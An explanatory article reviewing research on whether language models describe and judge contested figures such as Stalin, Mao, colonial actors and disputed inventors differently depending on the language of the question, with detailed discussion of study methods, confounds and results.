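# Do AI models judge Stalin, Mao and other contested national figures differently in different languages?

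## What it means for a judgment to change with the language

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models and answer in many languages. People ask them about history, including contested figures, whom different nations, or groups within one nation, judge in opposing ways. One such figure is Joseph Stalin, who led the Soviet Union from the 1920s until his death in 1953. Opinion surveys find far more respect for him in Russia than in Ukraine. Mao Zedong and many colonial rulers are also contested figures.

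Suppose someone asks the same model "Was Stalin a good leader?" in English, Russian and Ukrainian. The answers below are invented and are all written in English for convenience.

| Language of the question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| English | Stalin made the Soviet Union an industrial power and led it to victory in 1945. His police shot some 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, and his farm policy caused a famine that killed more than five million. He was a tyrant, not a good leader. |
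| Russian | Stalin took over a poor farming country, built its industry and won the war in 1945. Bad harvests and mistakes in farm policy led to a famine that took millions of lives in many regions. He was a harsh but effective leader in a desperate time. |
| Ukrainian | Stalin's government seized grain from Ukrainian villages, and close to four million Ukrainians starved. His police shot much of a generation of Ukrainian writers. Soviet soldiers won the war in spite of his blunders. A ruler who treats people this way cannot be a good leader. |

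### Four layers of a judgment

Each answer ends in a verdict, an overall evaluation of the person based on the facts presented. The English and Ukrainian verdicts agree, but the Russian one differs. The basis for the verdict differs across all three answers, in more than one way.

The answers differ in the facts they state. The English answer gives a famine toll for the whole Soviet Union and the Ukrainian one a toll for Ukraine, and both can be true. The answers also differ on causes. One attributes the famine to Stalin's policy, another partly to the weather, and the third to the seizure of grain. The Russian answer attributes victory in the war to Stalin, while the Ukrainian one attributes it to the soldiers, who won despite him. A reader could accept every date and number and still not know how far Stalin was responsible for the famine or the victory.

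Two answers might even agree on facts and causes but weigh them differently. One could treat the victory of 1945 as most important and the famine as terrible but secondary, while the other could reverse the order. Finally, the moral standard can differ. In the Russian answer, "good" means effective, judged by what the state achieved, while in the Ukrainian answer it depends on how a ruler treats the people in his power. Someone who judges by effectiveness may read a full list of the crimes and keep the same verdict.

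Differences in facts, causes and moral weighing call for different remedies. Researchers can use archives to correct a wrong number, and historians can use evidence to argue about a cause, but archives can't settle how much a victory weighs against a famine. If a study records only the model's verdict, readers can't tell which of the three changed with the language.

Facts are the easiest part of a judgment to test. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tested four models on plain factual questions, with varied wording and twenty answers to each. The researchers measured how much the distribution of answers differed between two languages, with 0 meaning no difference. The difference was 0.13 for capitals, but about 0.40 for cities of origin and for occupations. Part of any such difference is due to chance, which has a larger effect when many answers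 are plausible. Still, if the occupation a model gives for someone can change with the language, a change in the facts it gives about Stalin need not have a political explanation.

A chatbot's tendency to moralise can change with the language independently of its accuracy. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to three chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. It compared the 666 answers with a baseline from Western and Ukrainian experts, and separately recorded whether each answer moralised, for instance by calling an event "horrific". Google's Bard matched the baseline in about half of its English and Ukrainian answers but only about 30% of its Russian ones, and it also moralised less in Russian. Microsoft's Bing Chat was least accurate in Ukrainian but moralised slightly more in Ukrainian than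 in the other two languages. The answers date from September 2023, and each chatbot answered each question only once per language, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Tests with fictional stories come closest to isolating a model's moral standard. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave eight models up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. Each story supplies its own facts, so the model has no history to recall or leave out. When one model judged the same stories in two languages, its judgments correlated at 0.88 on average and typically differed by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the standard is fairly stable for fictional strangers, but the result may not hold for a ruler with a national following.

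### Selection and refusal

An answer can also mislead by what it leaves out. In the table, the Russian answer doesn't mention executions, and the Ukrainian one doesn't mention factories. Neither omission makes the answer false, but a reader who sees only one answer has no way to notice what is missing.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, measured this kind of selection for inventors, a related but less politically charged case. They asked eleven models in twelve languages about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one nation claims. The models named the Russian radio pioneer Alexander Popov in 85% of answers in Russian, compared with 48% in the other languages. They named Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, in 98% of answers in Chinese and 79% in the other languages. They named the Wright brothers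 in 98% or 99% of answers regardless of language. Neither ignorance nor answer length can fully explain these differences. The models named Popov in nearly half of their answers in other languages, and answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter than the rest.

Omissions are harder to identify in answers about political figures, because someone must first decide what the answer should include. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a model's failure to mention accusations of genocide against Stalin. As a working rule, they treat an accusation or a merit as missing when at least 80% of models mention it and the model being tested does not. The rule is practical, but most of the models on their panel are Western, and they concede that it may overstate omissions by the non-Western models.

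Refusals, in which the model declines to address the question, are easier to see. Noels and colleagues examined more than 156,000 responses to requests for information about 2,371 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% were refusals, but the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian. Some refusals are error messages or stock phrases, which probably come from a filter around the model. The model generates others itself, and a few of these may be accurate statements that it lacks information about the person.

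Refusals can also distort a comparison of verdicts. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) examines eight models' answers on Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. A model from the French company Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions. It chose "yes" in 82% of the Romansh answers it did give, compared with 17% of its German answers, an apparent reversal. If the refusals counted as "no", the Romansh figure would fall to about 48%.

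### How one model comes to answer in many languages

A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that its developer adjusts during training. It uses the same parameters for every language. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from many languages. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Further training with human examples and ratings, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant.

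Languages contribute very unequal amounts of training text. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes an open training collection with about 16 trillion tokens of English, 55% of the total, and 81 billion of Ukrainian, a ratio of roughly 200 to 1. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports that Ukrainian needs more than twice as many tokens per word as English. The gap in words is therefore wider than the gap in tokens. Ukrainian also needs more tokens per word than Polish or Czech, which Ovcharov takes as a sign that it is underrepresented in training text.

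The training text may differ between languages in content as well as quantity. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a study of open models in Russian, Ukrainian and English, starts from the expectation that writing in the three languages presents history and politics in systematically different ways. That is plausible for Stalin, but it is an assumption about the training text, not a measurement.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives evidence that a model partly uses the same internal features for different languages. The researchers asked a Claude model for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced its internal activity. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and the model then produced the word for "large" in the language of the question. The larger of two models shared more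 than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller one did. A model can therefore learn something from English text and use it in a Ukrainian answer.

Besides the common core, models have features specific to particular languages. Earlier research mostly found these in a model's first and last layers, the stages nearest to the incoming and outgoing words, whereas *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) concludes that they occur throughout the model. A common concept of "large" also tells us little about how a model will judge Stalin, because the texts about him disagree. The design of these models allows verdicts to be the same across languages or to differ, and only tests on actual questions can show which occurs.

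### Prompt language and language effect

The prompt language is the language of the user's question. The model may reason in a different one. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses models to score countries' political histories, the models often wrote their reasoning in English even when the prompt was in another language. The final answer is nearly always in the prompt language, as it was 99.2% of the time in the inventor study by Guey and colleagues. Most comparisons therefore change the language of the question and the answer together.

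A language effect is a difference in a model's answers caused by the prompt language rather than by chance, translation or scoring. A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence of a language effect. Translation is a problem even for one short question. Russian, for example, has several words for "leader", and one of them, *vozhd*, was a title of honour in Stalin's personality cult.

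A researcher who scores only the opening "yes" or "no" of a reply could report a change of judgment when the model has only changed how it uses those words. Asked "Wasn't Stalin a good leader?", a Japanese speaker may say "yes" to confirm that he was not. Huang and colleagues compared the opening "yes" or "no" of each reply with the sentence that followed. The two contradicted each other in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

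### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

A researcher can compare one model in two languages, two models in one language, or a Chinese model in Chinese with an American model in English. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of language. The third changes both the language and the model.

A little arithmetic shows what goes wrong. Take a scale from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) and some invented scores for Mao. A Chinese model gives him 0.70 in Chinese and 0.60 in English, and an American model gives him 0.30 in English. The gap between the Chinese model in Chinese and the American model in English is 0.40:

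0.70 − 0.30 = (0.70 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.30)

Language accounts for 0.10 of the gap and the difference between the models for 0.30. This split depends on which intermediate score is used to calculate it. If the American model gives Mao 0.35 in Chinese, using that score instead assigns 0.05 to language and 0.35 to the difference between the models. The two calculations agree only when changing the language shifts both models' scores by the same amount.

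Real models do not always give the same answer in every language. In the Swiss test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and the Mistral model did so on 50.0%. The size of the language effect varies by model, and an average over many models can hide that variation.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) make versions of all three comparisons in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. They had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages, and had each model rate how favourable its own description was. In a comparison of models in English alone, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with progressive values. Chinese models in Chinese rated many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher than American models in English did, and rated Hong Kong opposition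 politicians and Chinese human rights activists lower. This is the most striking contrast in the study, but Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that it combines the effect of language with that of the model's origin. Their averages by language come closer to isolating the effect of language, but each model answered only in the languages it supports, so the Arabic and English averages cover different sets of models.

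In Huang and colleagues' study of moral stories, judgments varied more between models than between languages. Two different models in the same language agreed less (a correlation of 0.81) than one model did with itself across languages (0.88). The stories contain no national heroes, so this pattern may not hold for Stalin or Mao.

### Why the difference has practical weight

Across 48 markets, 10% of adults already use a chatbot for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to survey figures in *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026). In the paper's own experiment, eight models judged 1,500 claims in eight languages. They distinguished true claims from false ones better in English than in any other language. The average advantage was small, but it was more than twice as large for the two smallest models.

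People usually ask in their own language and never see the answer the model would give in another. Guey and colleagues point out that nothing in the answer shows the user that it depends on the language. A student or journalist who works in one language has little reason to suspect this, and someone who reads only that language could not easily check.

The language of a question also does not reveal the nationality of the person who asks. Speakers of a language may live in several countries and disagree within each. Russian speakers live in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Latvia as well as in Russia. If two members of a family in Kharkiv asked about the famine their relatives lived through, one in Ukrainian and the other in Russian, a model could give them different accounts.

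## Studies of open answers: how models describe figures and whom they name

Most people who want to know about Stalin type something like "Tell me about Stalin" into a chatbot rather than ask it to rate him on a scale. Open questions like this let the model choose its own facts and tone, so the answers resemble what users see. The difficulty is turning thousands of free texts in several languages into comparable data. Buyl and colleagues scored how favourable each text was to the person it described, and Guey and colleagues counted which people each text mentioned. A smaller Nordic study relied on close reading.

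### How a description becomes a score

The study by Buyl and colleagues had two earlier versions, dated October 2024 and January 2025, before *npj Artificial Intelligence* published it in early 2026. The researchers started from Pantheon, a database of about 89,000 notable people drawn from Wikipedia. They kept people who were born after 1850, were still alive or had died after 1920, and had a Wikipedia article in each of the six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They then applied a popularity threshold, which was lower for politicians and soldiers than for most other occupations, but kept all the remaining activists and diplomats. This produced the list of 3,991 "political persons", although more than a quarter of them, including the Belgian footballer Romelu Lukaku, come from occupations with no obvious link to politics.

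The researchers gave each of the 19 models a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", and the model wrote a description. They then showed the same model its description in a new conversation in the same language, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five answers from "very negative" to "very positive", which were scored as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

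The researchers used this indirect wording because, in trials, models often refused when asked outright for a moral evaluation and refused less when the text seemed to come from somebody else. The score therefore measures the tone of an ordinary description, and a model might respond differently if asked directly, "Was he a good leader?"

Because a score for one person is noisy, the researchers also grouped people by political outlook. They used 61 tags adapted from the Manifesto Project, a scheme political scientists use to code party programmes. The tags mark support for or opposition to such things as the European Union, nationalisation and minority rights. GPT-4 assigned them from each person's English Wikipedia summary, which Buyl and colleagues admit may give the tags a Western slant. Snowden, the American whistleblower, is tagged for human rights and democracy, but also for a positive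 attitude to Russia, presumably because he has asylum and citizenship there. That last tag can therefore put him in the same group as Soviet marshals.

### What changed in Russian and Chinese

When prompted in Russian, the models were relatively favourable to people with tags about Russia or the Soviet Union, nationalisation, centralised government and state control of the economy. Buyl and colleagues interpret the overall Russian pattern as critical of the West. In Chinese, the models tended to favour people aligned with the People's Republic and were very negative about its critics. English, French and Spanish answers resembled one another, with higher scores for people associated with human rights, equality, peace and minorities.

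These results are relative, because the researchers subtracted the average score for each tag and the average for each language before comparing languages. A positive result for a group in Russian means that it scored higher than one would expect from its scores in other languages and from how high Russian scores are in general. It doesn't mean that the models praised anyone. For example, a hypothetical dictator who scored 0.30 in Russian and 0.20 in English would contribute to a "favourable" Russian result even though both descriptions were negative.

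These averages also partly reflect who built the models. According to the researchers' list of supported languages, all 19 models answered in English but only nine in Russian, and three of those (GigaChat, YandexGPT and Vikhr) come from Russian developers. Four of the nine models that answered in Chinese come from Chinese developers. If Russian-made models describe Soviet figures more favorably in every language, the Russian-language average will be higher even if no model's tone changes with the language.

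The October 2024 version largely avoids this problem. In it, Buyl and colleagues asked 17 models about 4,339 people in English and Chinese only, and 15 of the models answered in both languages. The researchers condensed each model's scores on the tags into two main dimensions, one of which roughly measured sympathy with critics of China. When the language changed from English to Chinese, 14 of the 15 models moved in the same direction on that dimension. This is good evidence of a language effect, but weaker than the same result from 15 unrelated models would be, because closely related models are likely to behave alike. The 15 models came from only seven companies and included four versions of Meta's Llama and three of OpenAI's GPT.

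This version also names individuals. The table lists some of those whose average scores differed most between the two languages.

| Higher scores in Chinese | Higher scores in English |
|---|---|
| Deng Xiaoping, China's leader after Mao | Jimmy Lai, Hong Kong newspaper publisher and government critic |
| Li Peng, premier during the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown | Nathan Law, exiled Hong Kong activist |
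| Peng Dehuai, Chinese marshal | Wang Jingwei, head of a Chinese government under Japanese occupation |
| Che Guevara, Argentine revolutionary | Tomoyuki Yamashita, Japanese general executed for war crimes |
| Mikhail Tukhachevsky, Soviet marshal | Ayman al-Zawahiri, leader of al-Qaeda |

Most of the names fit a simple pattern in which models describe the Chinese state's heroes more favorably and its enemies more harshly when writing in Chinese. Al-Zawahiri and Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's secret police, are exceptions, and both scored higher in English. Buyl and colleagues found no convincing explanation for a few others, such as the Italian princess Mafalda of Savoy.

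Neither version discusses a score for Stalin or Mao. The nearest evidence is that models prompted in Chinese gave higher scores to people tagged as favourable to Marxism and to Russia or the Soviet Union. This tells us little about how the models describe Stalin and Mao themselves, because the higher-scoring people named in the table include two of their victims. Mao dismissed Peng Dehuai in 1959 for criticising the Great Leap Forward, and Stalin's government shot Tukhachevsky in 1937. Stalin and Mao meet the date rules and are almost certainly in the sample, so anyone should be able to look up their scores in each language in the data the researchers have released.

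### Weak points in the scoring

In this method, the model that writes a description also rates it, in the same language. Stalin could therefore score higher in Russian than in English because the Russian description is kinder, or because the model is more likely to choose "positive" when the text and options are in Russian, even if the descriptions are equivalent. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that their score combines the two effects. A researcher could separate them by translating each description and having the model rate it in both languages, though translation would introduce some error.

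The rating question also combines the facts a description selects, the causes it gives and its moral tone in one score, so a change in score may come from any of the three. For example, a model may infer that a writer disapproves of Stalin from a description that soberly lists the dead of 1937 and 1938 without condemning him.

Average scores also differed by language, which makes it harder to interpret the gap for any one person. They were highest in Arabic and Chinese and lowest in Russian. Suppose Mao scored 0.70 in Chinese and 0.60 in English, and the average person scored 0.08 higher in Chinese. Most of Mao's gap would then reflect the general difference between the languages. The researchers explain that subtracting this difference would introduce errors. Every model gave the top score to Nicholas Winton, who organised the rescue of Jewish children from Prague in 1939, and the subtraction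 would create a disagreement about him that doesn't exist. They instead looked only at the people with the largest gaps, which is sensible but leaves ordinary gaps hard to interpret.

Results for any single person also rest on few answers. The total of 307,307 responses is one per person for each combination of model and language, so Stalin has about nine ratings in Russian, on a five-step scale. The researchers then discarded about 14% of all responses because the model refused or its description didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary. YandexGPT, for example, answered a question about Hunter Biden by referring the user to a web search. GigaChat reached the rating step for the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny but then produced a request to change the subject. If models avoid the most sensitive people most often in one language, the remaining scores make answers in that language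 look less contentious than they are.

The form of each language matters too. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are official in mainland China, rather than the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A model asked about Mao in traditional characters might draw on different texts. The Arabic prompts used the formal standard language, which few people speak at home.

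The researchers collected the answers in November and December 2024 from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have replaced these models several times since, so the results are evidence that language can affect how models judge named leaders, but they don't measure what users get today. The size of the effects is also open to question. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told the science news site PsyPost that the differences in outlook between models "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", but argued that they could still matter because so many people use the models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

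### Who invented the radio?

The inventor study by Guey and colleagues is a cleaner experiment. Ten of its eleven models date from 2026, every model answered in every language, and the outcome is simply whether an answer mentions a given person. The researchers wrote 1,380 questions in the twelve languages about the 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. They put each question to every model five times in June 2026, which left 75,896 answers to analyse.

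The researchers assigned each claimant the main language of the country that chiefly claims the credit. They assigned Nikola Tesla English, despite his Serbian origin, because his claim is mainly associated with the United States. They then compared how often the models named each person in that language and in the other eleven.

| Claimant | Invention | Associated language | Named in that language | Named in other languages | Difference in points |
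|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% | +37 |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% | +19 |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% | +15 |
| Philipp Reis | Telephone | German | 65% | 51% | +14 |
| Jagadish Chandra Bose | Radio | Hindi | 36% | 29% | +7 |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% | +6 |
| Peter Mansfield | Magnetic resonance imaging | English | 98% | 94% | +4 |
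| Alexander Graham Bell | Telephone | English | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Nicolae Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% | −1 |

Popov's gain is by far the largest. His odds of being named rise about sixfold, while Guey and colleagues summarise the typical effect as an odds ratio of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the models name someone in half of their answers, the odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.80 gives 1.8 to 1, or about 64% of answers. For someone the models already name in 90% of answers, the same ratio raises the figure only to about 94%. On average, asking in a claimant's associated language raised the chance of a mention by 6.3 percentage points.

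The models named Bell, Isaac Newton and the Wright brothers in 98% to 100% of answers in every language, so the rates for these famous English-speaking claimants could hardly vary. These counts could hide real differences. If a model presented Bell as the main inventor in its English answer but mentioned him only in passing in its Italian one, both answers would still count as naming him.

Magnetic resonance imaging served as a control. English is the associated language of all three main claimants, so competing national claims can't explain a gain in English. The models still named these claimants 2 to 4 points more often in English, which makes gains of that size weak evidence of a national pattern. Popov's gain is clearly far above that range, but those of Meucci and Bose are not.

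Guey and colleagues' results only partly support their comparison of language to a switch that activates different national versions of history. Models name Paulescu no more often in Romanian, and they name Carl Wilhelm Scheele, the Swedish claimant to the discovery of oxygen, no more often in Swedish. They name Bose slightly more often in Hindi, but nearly two-thirds of Hindi answers still leave him out.

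Official commemoration explains part of the variation. The researchers counted up to eight signs of commemoration for each claimant, such as a holiday, a stamp, a statue or a place in school textbooks. The more signs a claimant had, the more he gained in the associated language. Popov has all eight, including an annual Radio Day, and owes much of his standing to a Soviet campaign. Yet Choe Yun-ui, the Korean claimant to movable type, has none and still gains 11 points in Korean. Governments also promote or suppress the memory of rulers, so commemoration could have a similar effect on answers about Stalin, but data on inventors can't show that it does.

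Two language models scored the answers, and neither scored its own. They agreed on 98.4% of decisions about whether an answer named a person, but no human checked a sample, and both models could make the same error. For example, both might recognise Popov's name more easily in Cyrillic than in Korean script. The researchers reply that the effect persists, with an odds ratio of 1.49, among claimants whose associated language uses the Latin alphabet. This check is weaker than it looks, because answers in Russian, Chinese, Korean and Hindi would normally write even "Meucci" in their own script. Still, finding a name in a text is easy for a modern model, and a shared error would have to be very large to produce Popov's 37 points.

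Only 4.6% of answers presented one claimant as the settled inventor and left out all rivals. The share was low largely because most questions already named two rivals, as in "Who invented the radio, Popov or Marconi?" It was 3.1% for those questions and 11.2% for questions that only asked who invented something. It also varied by subject, at 23.6% for insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting is better known than Paulescu, and zero for calculus.

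The language effect was also stronger for the simple questions, with an odds ratio of 3.01. That is enough to take a claimant from being named in 50% of answers to about 75%. Ordinary users are more likely to ask "Who invented the radio?" than to supply a list of candidates, so the study's overall averages probably understate what they encounter.

### A mention is not a verdict

The models named the Italian Guglielmo Marconi in nearly all answers, whatever the language, and Popov appeared beside him more often in Russian. This does not show that Russian answers credit Popov instead of Marconi. An answer counts as naming both men whether it credits Marconi and adds that Russians honour Popov, or credits Popov and calls Marconi a clever businessman. Guey and colleagues did not record which claimant an answer put first, and they stress that naming a person is not the same as endorsing the claim.

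Guey and colleagues also tried a measure somewhat closer to a judgment, which they treat as exploratory. The two scoring models sorted each answer by whether it presented a single inventor, a main inventor with rivals, or an open dispute. The models agreed on only 79.1% of answers, mostly because they drew the line between the last two categories differently. If model judges disagree about how open an answer leaves the question of who invented the radio, they may well disagree about how harsh an answer is on Stalin.

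For a ruler, the method would count the events mentioned instead of rival names. Suppose, for illustration, that a model mentioned the famine of the early 1930s in 95% of its English answers about Stalin and 60% of its Russian ones. That would be a serious difference in what readers learn. The verdict could still be "tyrant" in both languages if the Russian answers condemned him for the executions instead. Two answers can also list the same events but weigh them differently and reach different verdicts.

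Buyl and colleagues measured roughly how models judge figures, but didn't record the facts behind those judgments. Guey and colleagues recorded who appears in the answers, with no measure of judgment. Using both methods on the same answers about Stalin would show whether answers with a friendlier tone in one language also leave out events.

### Colonial history in Finnish, Swedish and English

There is much less evidence on colonialism. For *Whose story wins?*, Pelevina and Mervaala (2026) asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral's chatbot which were the most central "colonialist actors" in the Nordic countries or the Arctic. They asked in Finnish, Swedish and English between August 2025 and January 2026, with and without the word "historically". They read the answers closely to see whose perspective dominated, but did not score them or compare them with a fixed standard.

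The chatbots mostly listed states, the Lutheran church and sometimes mining companies. They described the forced assimilation of the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and north-western Russia, and none denied that colonialism had taken place or played it down. Which actors they named, and in what order, varied with the model and the language. The article gives no counts by language, so readers can't tell how much of this variation would disappear if someone asked the same question again.

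Differences between the models were easier to see. DeepSeek gave the broadest answers, covering overseas ventures as well as the north, and was the only model to mention groups that had resisted. In some answers, ChatGPT called Nordic colonial influence "relatively limited compared to other European powers". All three models tended to answer in short lists that gave little context and largely left out the views of the colonised people. This omission seems to have occurred in every language tested, so a comparison between languages would not reveal it.

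The wording of a question also strongly influenced the answers. When Pelevina and Mervaala asked how NATO's growing presence undermines the security of Indigenous peoples, the chatbots described land being militarised and local voices being ignored. When they asked how it improves that security, ChatGPT and Mistral wrote about better infrastructure and inclusive forums, while DeepSeek mostly stayed critical. A small difference in connotation between a Finnish and an English prompt could therefore change the answers in a way that looks like a language effect. Misunderstanding a term can do the same. ChatGPT and DeepSeek both took the Finnish term for "climate obstructionism" to mean obstructing climate change, almost the opposite of its meaning, until the researchers added the English term in brackets.

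The researchers tested Finnish and Swedish, the majority languages of two states that colonised Sámi lands, but no Sámi language or Greenlandic. The study therefore can't show whether models give a different history when asked in the language of a colonised people. The researchers also asked about actors in general, not individual rulers.

A brief search found no audits of how models describe named colonial rulers in French, Dutch, Hindi or Arabic, though some may exist. The data from Buyl and colleagues can fill only a little of this gap. Their six languages include French and Arabic but not Hindi, and their date rules exclude Leopold II of Belgium, who died in 1909, and Cecil Rhodes, who died in 1902. Winston Churchill meets those rules, so comparing his Arabic and English scores would be a start.

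Popov's case is also a poor guide to what such an audit would find. Russian is the language of the country that honours him, and few other countries have a stake in his claim. But colonised countries often kept the language of the empire that ruled them. French is an official language both in Belgium and in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where Leopold's regime killed people or worked them to death to collect rubber. Someone asking about him in French could be from either country.

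## Experiments that ask models for a verdict

Researchers can also ask a model for a verdict instead of a description, usually by making it choose from a list of answers. Such questions are easy to repeat and compare across languages, but they are further from how people ordinarily use models, and an answer like "approve" comes without reasons. Most of these experiments concern leaders in office or disputes between states, and only a few include dead rulers.

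### Approval ratings for leaders in office

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) had each of eight models answer 39 questions about the leaders of 197 states, in English and Mandarin. They adapted the questions, which cover general approval, policy, character, feelings and the country's prospects, from American and European opinion polls. They ran the experiment in May 2025 and included only leaders in office that April, so the results cover Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin but not Mao or Stalin.

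The models chose one of four answers, ranging from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve", which the researchers scored as −1, −0.33, +0.33 and +1. A leader's score is the average over the 39 questions. The researchers used ratings from V-Dem, a research project on political systems, to classify the leaders as authoritarian or democratic. All eight models scored the democratic group higher in both languages, but for most models the gap was smaller in Mandarin.

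A higher score for autocrats in Mandarin can reflect greater leniency towards all leaders. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average for authoritarian leaders rose from disapproval in English (−0.146) to approval in Mandarin (+0.053), but its average for democratic leaders also rose, from −0.006 to +0.205. The increases were 0.199 and 0.211, so the gap between the groups widened slightly. One step on the answer scale is worth 0.67, so an increase of 0.2 is what would result if Gemini chose the next more favourable answer to about three questions in ten.

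The table gives the same calculation for all eight models, with the gap defined as the democratic average minus the authoritarian one.

| Model | Change for authoritarian leaders, English to Mandarin | Change for democratic leaders | Gap in English | Gap in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | +0.48 | +0.34 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.20 | +0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.19 | +0.14 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
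| Qwen3-235B | +0.17 | +0.09 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.13 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.09 | +0.02 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Grok 3 Beta | +0.04 | +0.05 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | +0.03 | −0.02 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Unlike Gemini, DeepSeek V3 rated only authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin, which general leniency can't explain. The researchers' statistical test supports a narrower gap for DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, Ministral and GPT-4o. Claude's narrowing could be due to chance, and Claude left about a third of the questions unanswered in each language. Grok gave no usable answer to 68.5% of the Mandarin questions, so its results are weak evidence.

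Some leaders ranked similarly in English and Mandarin. Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led Myanmar's 2021 coup, was among the five lowest-scoring leaders for all eight models in English and for six of them in Mandarin. Xi Jinping was among the top five for DeepSeek and Qwen, the two Chinese models, in both languages. For Xi, the model's origin seems to matter at least as much as the prompt language.

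The average score again doesn't show which part of a judgment changed, because it combines questions about competence, such as whether a leader "can get things done", with questions about character, such as whether the leader cares about people.

Another test in the study came closer to measuring the moral standard the models apply. The models rated their agreement with 30 statements from the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire designed to detect authoritarian attitudes. All eight models agreed more in Mandarin, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Llama 4 Maverick's average on the six-point scale rose from 2.79 to 3.86, past the midpoint of 3.5. The models may apply a more authoritarian standard in Mandarin, which would favour a ruler like Mao. But agreeing is always the authoritarian answer on the F-scale, so a model that agrees more readily with any statement in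 Mandarin would also score higher.

### Role models, living and dead

The role-model test in the same study does include historical figures. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked each model to name role models for 222 nationalities, without mentioning politics. Gemini then classified each person as political or not, and each political figure as democratic or authoritarian. Two people checked 100 of these classifications, and each disputed four.

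Political figures made up 38.0% of the names the models gave in English and 45.3% in Mandarin. The share of these political figures who were authoritarian rose from 35.9% in English to 42.0% in Mandarin. The names included dead rulers such as Fidel Castro of Cuba and Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan. The change in the balance between authoritarian and democratic figures was statistically significant for five of the eight models. Ministral-8B named a smaller share of authoritarian figures in Mandarin than in English.

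The classification rules make this result hard to interpret. Anyone who served in a government counts as authoritarian if the country had no free multiparty elections at the time. That rule covers most kings and many founders of states. If a model answering in Mandarin named more figures from before the age of elections, a larger share of its figures would count as authoritarian even if it did not view dictators more favorably.

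The term "role model" is also a problem because a model may take it to mean an important person rather than an admirable one. So the researchers tried other wordings with three models and 20 countries. The table shows the share of political figures that Gemini classified as authoritarian.

| Model | "Role model", English / Mandarin | With a definition of a positive role model | "Famous" person |
|---|---|---|---|
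| DeepSeek V3 | 33% / 63% | 19% / 35% | 69% / 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31% / 64% | 27% / 67% | 56% / 78% |
| GPT-4o | 33% / 43% | 31% / 31% | 44% / 55% |

When asked about role models in Mandarin, DeepSeek gave answers similar to those it gave about famous people in either language, so the Chinese term for "role model" may have suggested prominence more than virtue. Defining the term removed the difference between languages for GPT-4o, reduced it for DeepSeek and left it intact for Llama. Each percentage is based on only a few names, but the test shows that one ambiguous word can account for some of an apparent change in values.

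### Antonescu and Ceaușescu in four languages

In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) put 14 disputed statements to 13 models in Romanian, English, Hungarian and Russian. The study mentions two dictators by name. The models responded to each statement with yes or no, a number from 1 to 10, and a short essay.

The researchers ran the questions four times under identical conditions, which shows how much answers vary by chance. Models gave the same yes-or-no answer in all four runs in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian.

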